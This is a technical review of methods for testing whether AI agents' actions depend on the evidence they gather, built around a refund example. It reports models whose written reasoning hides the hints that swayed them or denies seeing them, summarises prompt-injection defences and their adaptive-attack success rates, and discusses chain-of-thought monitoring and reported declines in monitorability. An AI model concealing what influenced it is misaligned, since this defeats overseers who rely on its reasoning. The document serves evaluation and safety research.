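| Questions needing several pages | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions needing several pages | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking a factual claim | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Checking a factual claim | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

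Withholding the search results lowered GPT-4o's score by about 13 points, because it could already answer many of the questions without them. Misleading results lowered its score by 63 points, so a test that only withheld results would have understated how much it depended on its searches. An agent can do fairly well without evidence and still do very badly when the evidence is wrong, like the invented agent that refunds by default but stops when the status is negative.

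These scores don't show what the agents did with the misleading pages. An agent that believed the pages would get the question wrong, and so would one that read them and gave up. To tell the two agents apart, we would have to compare their answers with the content of the pages. A refund test that counts only refunds has the same problem, because an agent that crashes or runs out of time also issues no refund.

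Misleading results also lower scores when they are on a related topic. When Zhang and colleagues used paragraphs of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on the questions needing several pages, still far below its 22.3 with no results. But it scored 39.1 when only an early result was misleading and later searches could return correct pages. This is another reason to keep an altered record altered for the whole run.

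A neutral replacement helps separate the effect of what a text says from the effect of having more text in the prompt. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used one to study how stored memories affect actions. In one scenario, an agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory says that the user skims novels. The agent may then set the merge tool's validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive", even though the user's reading habits are irrelevant to the catalogue.

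The researchers ran 105 such scenarios with no memories, with memories suggesting a trait such as impatience or thrift, and with neutral memories of similar length, format and detail. They ran each five times and counted how often the important settings were worse than in the runs without memories. Across eight models, this happened to 5–12% of the settings with neutral memories and 38–83% with memories suggesting a trait. The 5–12% is how much settings can change when the added text has no particular message, and the rest is the effect of what the memories said.

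These percentages are high partly because the researchers refined the scenarios to maximize the effect. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers gave each scenario memories from a different scenario, with no words in common, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

In this study the agent called the right tool in both cases, and only the settings changed. A test that recorded only whether the agent called the tool would have shown no dependence. For the refund agent, we should therefore record whether it issued a refund and separately count refunds of the wrong charge or amount.

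### SafeActBench with records withheld or contradicted

Lin and colleagues ran this kind of test on 43 of SafeActBench's single-action cases, in which acting is correct once the agent has gathered the evidence. They used three agents: DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness, GLM-5.2 in ZCode and Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code. In the withheld condition, they made one decisive record unavailable. For 22 cases, they also made a contradicted version by changing a field so that the action was no longer justified. Each run started from the beginning in a fresh session, so two runs could differ before the agent reached the record.

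Withholding a decisive record lowered the rate of action by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the agent, and contradicting one lowered it by 54.5 to 70.0 points. All three agents' actions therefore depended heavily on the evidence, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs in which a decisive record was missing.

The averages hide large differences between individual cases. DeepSeek completed 42 cases both with and without the record, and it acted in 41 of them when it had the record. When the record was withheld, it stopped in 19 of those 41 and still acted in 22. Each case was run only once per condition, so we can't tell how many of these results would change if the cases were run again. Lin and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation between cases but not between repeated runs of the same case.

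The agents that still acted without the missing record seem to have looked for it. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. Agents also called that tool more often when the record was missing, with DeepSeek's average rising from 1.12 to 2.57 calls per case. Lin and colleagues caution that an agent may have asked the tool for a different record, or called it after acting, so these counts don't prove that the agent acted after seeing that the record was missing.

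The researchers then kept the record unavailable and changed other things about the run. In the *evidence package* condition, they presented the relevant tool responses to the agent directly. In the *requester claim* condition, the person making the request said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The table shows the number of cases in which each agent acted, out of 43 unless it says otherwise:

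| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record available | 41 of 42 | 36 | 42 |
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Withheld, with evidence package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Withheld, with requester claim | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Withheld, with a note that the task was urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 of 42 |
| Withheld, with a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

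The requester's assurance made the agents less likely to act. It may have drawn their attention to the missing record or made them suspicious. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents responded more to the conflicting claim than to missing evidence alone, but caution that the results don't show how the agents interpreted the situation. The evidence package had a clear effect only on Qwen, and the urgency note and the warning had no clear effect on any agent.

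The result of a removal test can depend on what the requester says about the missing record. With the same record missing, DeepSeek acted in 23 cases when the requester said one thing about it and in 6 when the requester said another. A test using only one of these statements would have found either moderate or very strong dependence on the record.

It is also uncertain whether contradicting the record has a stronger effect than removing it. The researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek and GLM in Inspect, the harness that all the models shared. In the cases that had both a withheld and a contradicted version, DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 under either condition, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 when the record was withheld and 6 of 22 when it was contradicted. Part of the larger drop reported for contradiction may therefore come from which cases had a contradicted version.

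### Receiving the right value and answering with it

An action can also go wrong when the correct evidence is in the prompt, because the agent takes its answer from somewhere else. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* examined this with 158 multiple-choice questions that require a chemistry simulator. The simulator writes a report, and the agent can have it write a second file with the same results to more decimal places. In one question, the report gives a pH of 2.751 and the second file gives 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option, 2.750.

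The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 simulations the agents requested. For each run, they checked whether the simulation had produced the correct value, whether the agent had received it, and whether the agent had answered with it. When the harness pasted the report into the prompt, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 95.3% of the runs where it had received the correct value. When the harness gave the model only a table of contents and let it open the report itself, that rate fell to 82.4%.

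Those percentages come from runs with different simulations, so the researchers also did a frozen test. They took 131 of GPT-5.2's runs, stopped each at its first successful simulation, and rebuilt the files as they had been at that moment. They then let the model continue three times with the report in the prompt and three times with the table of contents. The model could read files and submit an answer, but not run the simulator again. It answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report and 243 of 393 with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). The evidence was identical in both conditions, so the difference came from how the harness delivered it.

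When the researchers told the models to answer from the report, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had received the correct value. Telling them to round properly didn't help. This suggests that the errors came mainly from which file the models used, not from an inability to round.

The extra digits also show where an answer came from, much as a random refund identifier does. In a version of the test without answer options, GPT-5.4 received no part of the report in 97 of 145 runs, and in 87 of those its answer had more digits than the report prints. If both files had shown the value in the same form, nobody could have told from the answer which file the agent used.

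### Replaying one step at a time

Some security systems re-run the agent while it is working. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe a defence against prompt injection that does this before every tool call:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results so that they keep their facts but no longer read like commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral statement that the text calls for one to be sent.
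3. The agent receives the rewritten results, together with an exact copy of its own earlier actions, and proposes its next step again.
4. If the same call or a close equivalent appears, the harness executes the original call. Otherwise it blocks it.

Copying the earlier actions in step 3 is called *teacher-forced replay*. If the agent instead repeated the whole task using the rewritten results, small differences would build up. It might search in a different order, or make one call at a time instead of three together. By the fifth step the two runs could be doing different things for reasons unrelated to any attack, and AttriGuard would block harmless calls.

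In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the option a web-browsing agent had chosen at its first step and let it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run in only 28% of cases. Some divergence was inevitable because the agent had to begin differently, but after one step the two runs were often on quite different web pages.

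Drift matters less when we compare refund rates over many runs, because the runs with unchanged evidence drift too. AttriGuard replays each step once and compares the replayed calls with the original ones individually, so it can't average out the drift.

However, teacher forcing, like leave-one-out scoring, keeps whatever the agent has already written about the record, which can hide the record's influence. The test includes that influence only if the agent continues freely from the moment the record arrives.

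AttriGuard also tests for a different kind of dependence. It is meant to catch actions the agent takes because a tool result told it to, whereas verification checks for actions the agent takes because a tool result established a fact. He et al. give the example of a user who asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page is supposed to affect who gets the email, so AttriGuard should allow that.

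If we apply AttriGuard to C2's refund, the rewritten record will still contain the status "duplicate". An agent should request the refund again whether it relies on the status or ignores it, so AttriGuard will allow the refund in both cases. A verification test would need to do the opposite, changing the fact and keeping the wording the same.

Replaying every step is feasible. In tests on AgentDojo, AttriGuard took about three times as long as an unprotected agent and, with Llama 3.3 70B, used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process). None of the standard attacks succeeded. When attackers could adapt to the defence, they succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama. But AttriGuard lowered Llama's success on ordinary travel tasks by about 20 percentage points. These tasks can involve up to 18 tool calls, and He and colleagues think that Llama's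 choices varied enough between the original run and the replay for AttriGuard to block legitimate calls.

### Alterations that do not fit the rest of the record

If we change C2's status to "not a duplicate" but leave the note "customer charged twice in error" underneath, the agent has to choose which to rely on. It might also infer that it is being tested. Its response then shows how it handles a contradictory record, which may differ from how it handles an ordinary negative one. One way to avoid this is to copy the layout and wording of real records for charges that turned out not to be duplicates.

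The history before the record can also conflict with the alteration. Suppose the agent has already emailed the customer that the shop's records confirm the double charge. If we then change the status, the agent may issue the refund to stay consistent with that email. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that editing the history while keeping the state of the world fixed measures only the direct effect of what the agent is shown. If the original information had already changed the world, we have to go back to an earlier point or change the history and the world together.

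They also describe an edit that keeps the words and changes only where they seem to come from. In one experiment they cite, researchers presented a false claim to models either as the model's own earlier thought or as something from the user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim more often when it seemed to come from somewhere else, by 23 to 93 percentage points. So when we replace a tool's result, the new text should arrive through the same tool. If a tester pastes the altered status into the customer's message, the agent may trust it more or less than it would trust the record.

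The result of any re-run depends on the alternative we choose. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a way to train agents that search for evidence. The method restores an earlier state, replays a decision once as the agent made it and once with a different action, and uses the difference in score to train the agent. The researchers point out that this difference depends on how they pick the alternative and on how the agent behaves afterwards.

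### When the saved state is incomplete

Restoring an agent's situation is easy in a benchmark but often impossible outside one. A shop can copy its own database, but it can't reset a bank's fraud checks or make a customer reply as if for the first time. A test has to simulate the checks and the replies, so its results depend on how accurate the simulation is.

A restored copy of an environment may be missing something even when its hash matches the original's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored them, and confirmed that the hashes matched. They then continued each run with a fixed script and no language model. The restored copy behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

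The saved copy didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed than in the original run. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so the problem showed up only when the researchers compared a copy with the original. After they saved the random-number position too, every copy matched. Even before this fix, the final outcome was the same in every run because the script retried any call that failed. A language model might have responded differently to the failures, but the experiment didn't test this.

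If we only want refund rates, the restored runs don't have to reproduce the original exactly. The agent only has to issue refunds about as often from the restored state as it would have in the live system. Reconstructing one particular run is much harder, and may be impossible if the model gives different responses to identical requests. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, none of the four responses they could compare matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34. He et al. also saw results vary between runs with the randomness turned off, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different machines.

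### Evidence that repeats other evidence

Overdetermination affects re-runs as much as attribution scores. When the payment processor's record and the shop's order log agree, changing the record to contradict the log is more informative than removing it, because the agent then has to choose between a record marked "not a duplicate" and a log with two charges. But if the agent still issues the refund, it may have ignored the record, or it may have read the record and given the log more weight.

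To distinguish these, we have to change the log as well and run all four combinations. *AgentSentry* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, uses a similar design. It replays the agent several times for each combination of a real or masked user request and an original or cleaned tool result. If an action still appears when the request is masked, but disappears when the tool result is also cleaned, it probably came from the tool result.

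The same design would work for the customer's complaint and C2's record. If the agent refunds whenever the customer complains of a double charge, whatever the record shows, the complaint determines the decision and the lookup isn't working as a safeguard. If it refunds only when the complaint and the record agree, the decision depends on both. With three sources there are eight combinations, and each one needs its own group of runs.

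### From a tendency to one refund

Even re-running the agent from a refund's exact history shows only how often it would issue that refund, which may not satisfy a shop that has to defend the one it issued. Xiao and colleagues get one definite comparison per case by making the model always pick its highest-scoring option and starting both continuations from the same state, but most agents don't run this way.

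*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) offers another solution for agents that make random choices. Its method saves the random numbers the model uses as it writes, then changes the user's request and generates the actions again with the same numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the text to random numbers that could have produced it, a step that saving the numbers makes unnecessary. Random events in the environment still have to be inferred. The operator also has to save the numbers during the original run, which is rarely possible with a hosted model.

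Without the random numbers, refund rates can still put limits on the answer. Let p be the refund rate with the original record and p′ the rate with the altered one. Of the runs that ended in a refund with the original record, the share that would have ended without one under the altered record is at least (p − p′)/p and at most (1 − p′)/p, or 100% if that is smaller. Applied to three pairs of rates, this gives:

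| Refund rate, "duplicate" | Refund rate, "not a duplicate" | Share of refunds that depended on the status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2% | 98–100% |
| 90% | 50% | 44–56% |
| 95% | 90% | 5–11% |

If the rates come from the saved history of C2's own refund, and nothing else distinguishes the original run from the re-runs, we can read each range as the probability that this refund depended on the status. For the agent in the top row, the shop can be almost certain that it did. For the agent in the middle row, the probability is close to one half, and more runs won't narrow the range much because it comes from the rates themselves. The re-runs require the same version of the model that issued the refund, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time anyone checks.

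## What the agent's written reasoning can show

Many agents briefly describe what they plan to do before they do it. Before refunding C2, an agent might write "The record shows a duplicate, so I will refund it." This text is the agent's *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, and it is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the action. Anyone can open the record to check that it shows a duplicate. It is harder to check whether the refund depended on that status. The word "so" implies that it did, but the model produces "so" as it does any other word, by picking a likely continuation.

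The refund might depend on the record, on the written reasoning, on both or on neither. To find out, we can stop the agent just after it has written its reasoning, change the status in the record, in the reasoning or in both, and let it continue. The table gives invented results for two agents, in refunds per 100 runs:

| Status in the record | Status in the reasoning | Agent that relies on the record | Agent that relies on its own text |
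| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Duplicate" | "Duplicate" | 95 | 95 |
| "Duplicate" | "Not a duplicate" | 93 | 4 |
| "Not a duplicate" | "Duplicate" | 4 | 93 |
| "Not a duplicate" | "Not a duplicate" | 2 | 2 |

The agent that relies on the record rereads it before acting, so editing its reasoning has almost no effect on what it does. Its sentence about the duplicate may be true, but the refund doesn't depend on that sentence.

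For the agent that relies on its own text, the effect of changing the record depends on what the agent writes when nobody edits its reasoning. If it reports the status accurately, changing the record changes what it writes and therefore whether it issues the refund, so the refund rate falls from 95% to 2%. But if the customer's complaint leads it to write "the record shows a duplicate" whatever the record contains, changing the record lowers the refund rate only from 95% to 93%, even though the written reasoning still controls the refund. The image-cropping model that reported seeing objects that were not in its crops had a similar fault.

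### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known tests of written reasoning add a cue to the prompt, rather than editing the reasoning, and check whether the model mentions the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models changed their answers in response to the cues but didn't mention the cues in their explanations.

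In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied this test to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write at length before answering. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint even though their answers followed one.

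Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using the same kinds of hint and 498 questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When a hint had swayed them, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time if it was a user's suggested answer and 35.5% of the time if it appealed to consistency. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

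These rates depend on who or what does the classifying. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Comparing rates from 2025 and 2026 is therefore risky unless the same method produced both.

Acknowledgment rates also depend on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, a shop that saves only the agent's message to the customer may lose the more informative text.

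An agent may be especially unlikely to mention the evidence it is supposed to use. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. C2's record is closer to a helpful hint, so an agent could rely on it without mentioning it.

### Mentions without influence

In the hint tests, researchers know that a hint influenced the model and check whether the model mentions it. The refund presents the reverse problem, because the agent mentioned the record and we want to know whether the record had any influence.

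Suppose an agent mentions the record in all 100 of its refunds, but only 5 of the refunds depended on it. The agent would get a perfect score on a hint test, because the test covers only those 5 and each includes a mention. But anyone who took a mention as proof of dependence would be wrong about the other 95.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use a score that penalizes this. *Monitorability* is roughly how much a reader, usually another language model, can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score is

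share of influenced cases that the reader catches × share of uninfluenced cases that the reader clears

For the agent above, a reader who believed every mention would correctly identify all 5 influenced refunds but wrongly count the other 95 as influenced, so the score would be 1 × 0 = 0.

Xiong and colleagues tracked this score while training two small models with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. It usually rose quickly in the first 300 steps, then levelled off or fell. The gains coincided with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not come mainly from answers relying more on the reasoning, and checkpoints with high scores often paid less attention to the reasoning when answering. So a model's reasoning can become a better guide to what influenced the model even if its answers depend on that reasoning no more than before. Attention is only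 correlational evidence, though, and two small models are a weak basis for conclusions about larger ones.

Companies that build the largest models read the models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that this can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs. For example, an agent might write that it will refund an angry customer whatever the record shows. A shop would want to know that even if the refund turned out to be correct. A sentence giving the expected reason is much weaker evidence that the agent used the record, because an agent that ignored the record could write it just as easily.

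The written reasoning of newer models isn't necessarily easier to monitor. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. At most output lengths, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

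### Cutting the reasoning short

To test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, we have to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of the model's reasoning for each question, cut each sample off after every sentence in turn, and had the model answer from the part that remained. If the answer stops changing long before the reasoning ends, the later sentences probably didn't produce it.

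The written reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model's AQuA score rose from 28% to 43% when it could write down its steps, but it got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without written reasoning.

The accuracy gained from written reasoning is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on that reasoning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

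The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%. The original figure was still in the question, but the model followed its own altered text.

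Both tests change the written reasoning but leave the question in the prompt. Editing a refund agent's reasoning would likewise leave C2's record in the prompt. If we delete "the record shows a duplicate" and the agent still issues the refund, it may have read the status from the record again. This kind of test can therefore show that a sentence was unnecessary, but not that the agent ignored the evidence the sentence describes.

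### Planting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) plants a whole argument instead of a single mistake. The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven areas, including code, mathematics, law and scientific paper review. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only the cases where the argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached without it.

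A model's reasoning counts as faithful on an item if it meets three conditions:

- Without the planted argument, its reasoning and answer agree, or it explains any change of mind.
- The same is true with the planted argument.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning, its answer, or both.

Across 12 models with public weights, 49.7% of the outputs failed, mostly on the second condition. Often the model continued past the planted argument or accepted it, then gave an answer inconsistent with it, without identifying any error. Han and colleagues call some of these cases *silent corrections*. The pass rate was lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). The researchers suggest that a local error in code or mathematics has to be fixed before the model can finish, which encourages silent corrections, while a legal question allows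 several defensible arguments.

Pass rates were also lower for models that developers had first trained on worked examples and then trained with rewards for correct answers. The pass rate was 60.1% without the added rewards and 46.3% with them for MiMo-7B, and 61.4% and 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. This resembles the result for the image-cropping models, since rewarding correct answers does not directly reward a model for making its stated steps matter.

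An agent can fail RFEval's third condition even though it openly follows the evidence. Suppose the record gives C2's status as "duplicate", and we plant "the record shows that C2 is not a duplicate" in the agent's reasoning. A careful agent would reopen the record, write that its earlier statement was wrong, and issue the refund. The conclusion of its new reasoning and its action would both be the same as in the original run, so it would fail under RFEval's definition.

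### Easy questions and hard ones

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish the ways a model can respond to an error planted in its reasoning. They took questions a model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The model could then ignore the error silently, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. In the last case, the written reasoning was *load-bearing*, meaning the answer depended on it.

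They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), and a collection of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its normal accuracy in brackets, all in percentages:

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Harder reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
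| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Gemma and Llama followed the planted error more often on tasks they found harder. The kind of error also differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu compared tasks that were more alike. Changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Within the exam questions, which all have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. DeepSeek fits this pattern less well. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its own steps, but they also filtered its runs differently.

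The rates for the harder tasks are probably too high. Two people reviewed a random sample and judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the harder reasoning cases, compared with 44% in the original labels. They found rates of 15% for exam questions and zero for school mathematics, so the order of the tasks stayed the same.

The labels for silent and open correction were much less reliable. A language model had assigned them, and Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions on the 15,336 cases in which Gemma hadn't followed the error. Depending on the version, it labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of the cases as silent. Human annotators were far more consistent, agreeing with each other on 97.4% of a separate set of 500 cases. People can therefore tell whether a model corrected an error openly, but an automatic judge can be badly wrong.

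Jia and Mu argue that their test is also a proxy for how a model treats other text it didn't write, including false tool outputs. The proxy is imperfect because models may treat the same false claim differently in a tool's output than in their own reasoning. Re-running the agent with an altered observation directly tests whether its action depended on the lookup.

### Project Ariadne's unchanged answers

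Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar test. An agent built on GPT-4o answers a question, another step reverses the logic of the first line of its reasoning, and the agent continues from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity of the old and new answers from 0 to 1. The sensitivity score is

φ = 1 − similarity

A case counts as a violation if the similarity is above a threshold and the reversal is strong enough. Khanzadeh reports violation rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics, and calls such reasoning "Reasoning Theater".

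An unchanged answer doesn't establish that the agent's written reasoning is unfaithful. In the paper's main example, the agent has to start from a premise denying that humans cause global warming, and it still reaches its original answer. It might have ignored the premise, or it might have written that the premise was false and explained why. In the second case, the later reasoning would accurately describe how the agent reached its answer. Khanzadeh acknowledges that the agent "often identifies the contradiction in subsequent steps", but treats this as further evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. Settling the question would require separating open corrections from silent ones and then editing the open ones.

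The sample is also unclear. The description of the experiment gives 500 queries, but the discussion and conclusion refer to 30 audited traces with an overall violation rate of 0.767, or 23 out of 30. The category rates can't come from those 30 traces. A rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces (22 out of 23), and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 (11 out of 12), which makes 35 before counting any mathematics traces. Confusingly, the abstract gives 0.77 as the highest rate in factual and scientific areas. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, although the lower rate for mathematics agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely more on written steps when they need to calculate.

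### Editing the words or the activations

A model may follow an edited sentence because the sentence plays a part in its normal reasoning, or because an obvious contradiction in the text has disrupted its reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares text edits with a change to the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes for each piece of text.

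Their task resembles using gathered evidence. The prompt contains invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down the name it reaches at each step. The names are made up, so the model can't know the answer from training. For every step, the researchers prepared a second version of the prompt in which one altered fact leads to a different name, and worked out in advance which final answer should follow.

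They then made two kinds of change to the original run:

1. In the *text edit*, they replaced the name in the model's written step with the alternative name and let the model continue.
2. In the *activation patch*, they left the words alone. At one layer of the network, they replaced the activations for the written name with those from a run on the altered prompt.

A change counted only if the model gave the predicted new answer. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of activation patches. On matched cases, 111 answers switched only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. Patching a random position produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of cases, and patching after the model had answered never did.

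Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far answers depend on written steps. They may be right, but part of the gap between the text-edit and patching results could come from the patching method. When they patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write all its reasoning again, the answer switched in only 83% of cases. If editing a written step switches the answer more often than that, some of the gap probably arises because a patch at one layer transfers the new information incompletely.

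That 83% also measures the link from evidence to answer. The study therefore tested both links on the same task, which few other studies of written reasoning do, and found that both were strong.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results on difficulty seem to conflict with Jia and Mu's. The patching rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% as the chain grew from two steps to six. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% to 29.7%, so the written steps seemed to matter less on the harder problems. However, Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer as following the planted error, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required one specific answer. A weak model that accepts a changed first step but makes a mistake four steps later would count as following the error in Jia and Mu's test but not in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's.

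### Relying on more than the argument uses

Suppose the agent writes three sentences before the refund: that C2 is a duplicate, that the policy allows refunds of duplicates, and that the customer has shopped there for nine years. The first two are enough to justify the refund. If removing the third makes the agent noticeably less likely to issue it, the agent's decision depends on a sentence that the justification doesn't need.

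Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, turn this idea into a score. A language model reads the reasoning and marks, for each step, a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to justify it. The researchers then compare the predictions of the model under test when it has the whole reasoning, only the marked steps, or none of the earlier steps. The score is

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

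where D₂ is the information that the marked steps provide about what comes next, and D₁ is the extra information from all the other earlier steps. If D₂ is 0.97 bits and D₁ is 0.03 bits, the score is 3%.

To test the score, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B the answer from its own earlier response, told it that an expert considered the answer correct, and instructed it not to mention the tip. The average score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require several facts. When they secretly gave it an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole response rose, most clearly on the questions that require several facts. The score therefore responds to hidden help and gives some indication of where that help entered. But these are small shifts in averages, and a single refund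 with a score of 5% could be normal.

The model also tended to be less certain about answers with higher scores, with rank correlations between score and uncertainty of 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the model and task. The scores had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct. RFEval likewise found no significant link between faithfulness and accuracy after controlling for differences between models and tasks, so a good record of correct refunds doesn't show that the agent's explanations are faithful.

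The method keeps the original question in the prompt throughout, so if we treated C2's record as part of the question, the score would not measure how much the refund depends on it. We would have to treat the lookup result as one of the steps. Even then, an agent that wrote "the record shows a duplicate" regardless of the status could get a good score, because its refund would depend on the sentence that justifies it.

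### When the model has to write its steps down

There is a good argument for trusting written reasoning on some tasks. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a problem needs a longer chain of calculations than that allows, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text it has written so far. Changing those results should then change the answer, and reading them should show how the model reached it.

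The experiments partly support this. Lanham and colleagues' model relied most on its written reasoning for algebra, where it was least accurate without it, and changing a number misled Gemma far more often on hard arithmetic than on easy arithmetic. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues which found that reasoning is easier to monitor when a task requires multi-step computation. But in Xiong and colleagues' own tests, reasoning was consistently harder to monitor on harder tasks. A model may need its written steps and still leave out some of what influenced them.

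Whether this argument applies to a refund depends on how much calculation the check requires. The model could read one status field and issue a refund without writing anything. It may even have settled on the refund before it starts to write, which researchers examine by reading its internal activity. If the agent instead had to reconcile 40 payments with 38 orders to find the one that C2 duplicates, it would probably need to keep a written tally, which would be worth reading. The agent would also need written text if the harness dropped the record from a long conversation and kept only the agent's note about it.

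New designs may weaken the argument. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets the network repeat some of its internal computation. Such a model can do more work between written words, so it has less need to write down intermediate results. Forkast describes the model's reasoning traces as significantly less legible than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

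Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend written reasoning on different grounds. They argue that any short explanation leaves things out, so one that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the cases counted as unfaithful in the usual sense. But replacing all the reasoning in those cases with three dots changed many of the answers, up to 60% in one setting, so the reasoning had mattered even though it didn't mention the hint.

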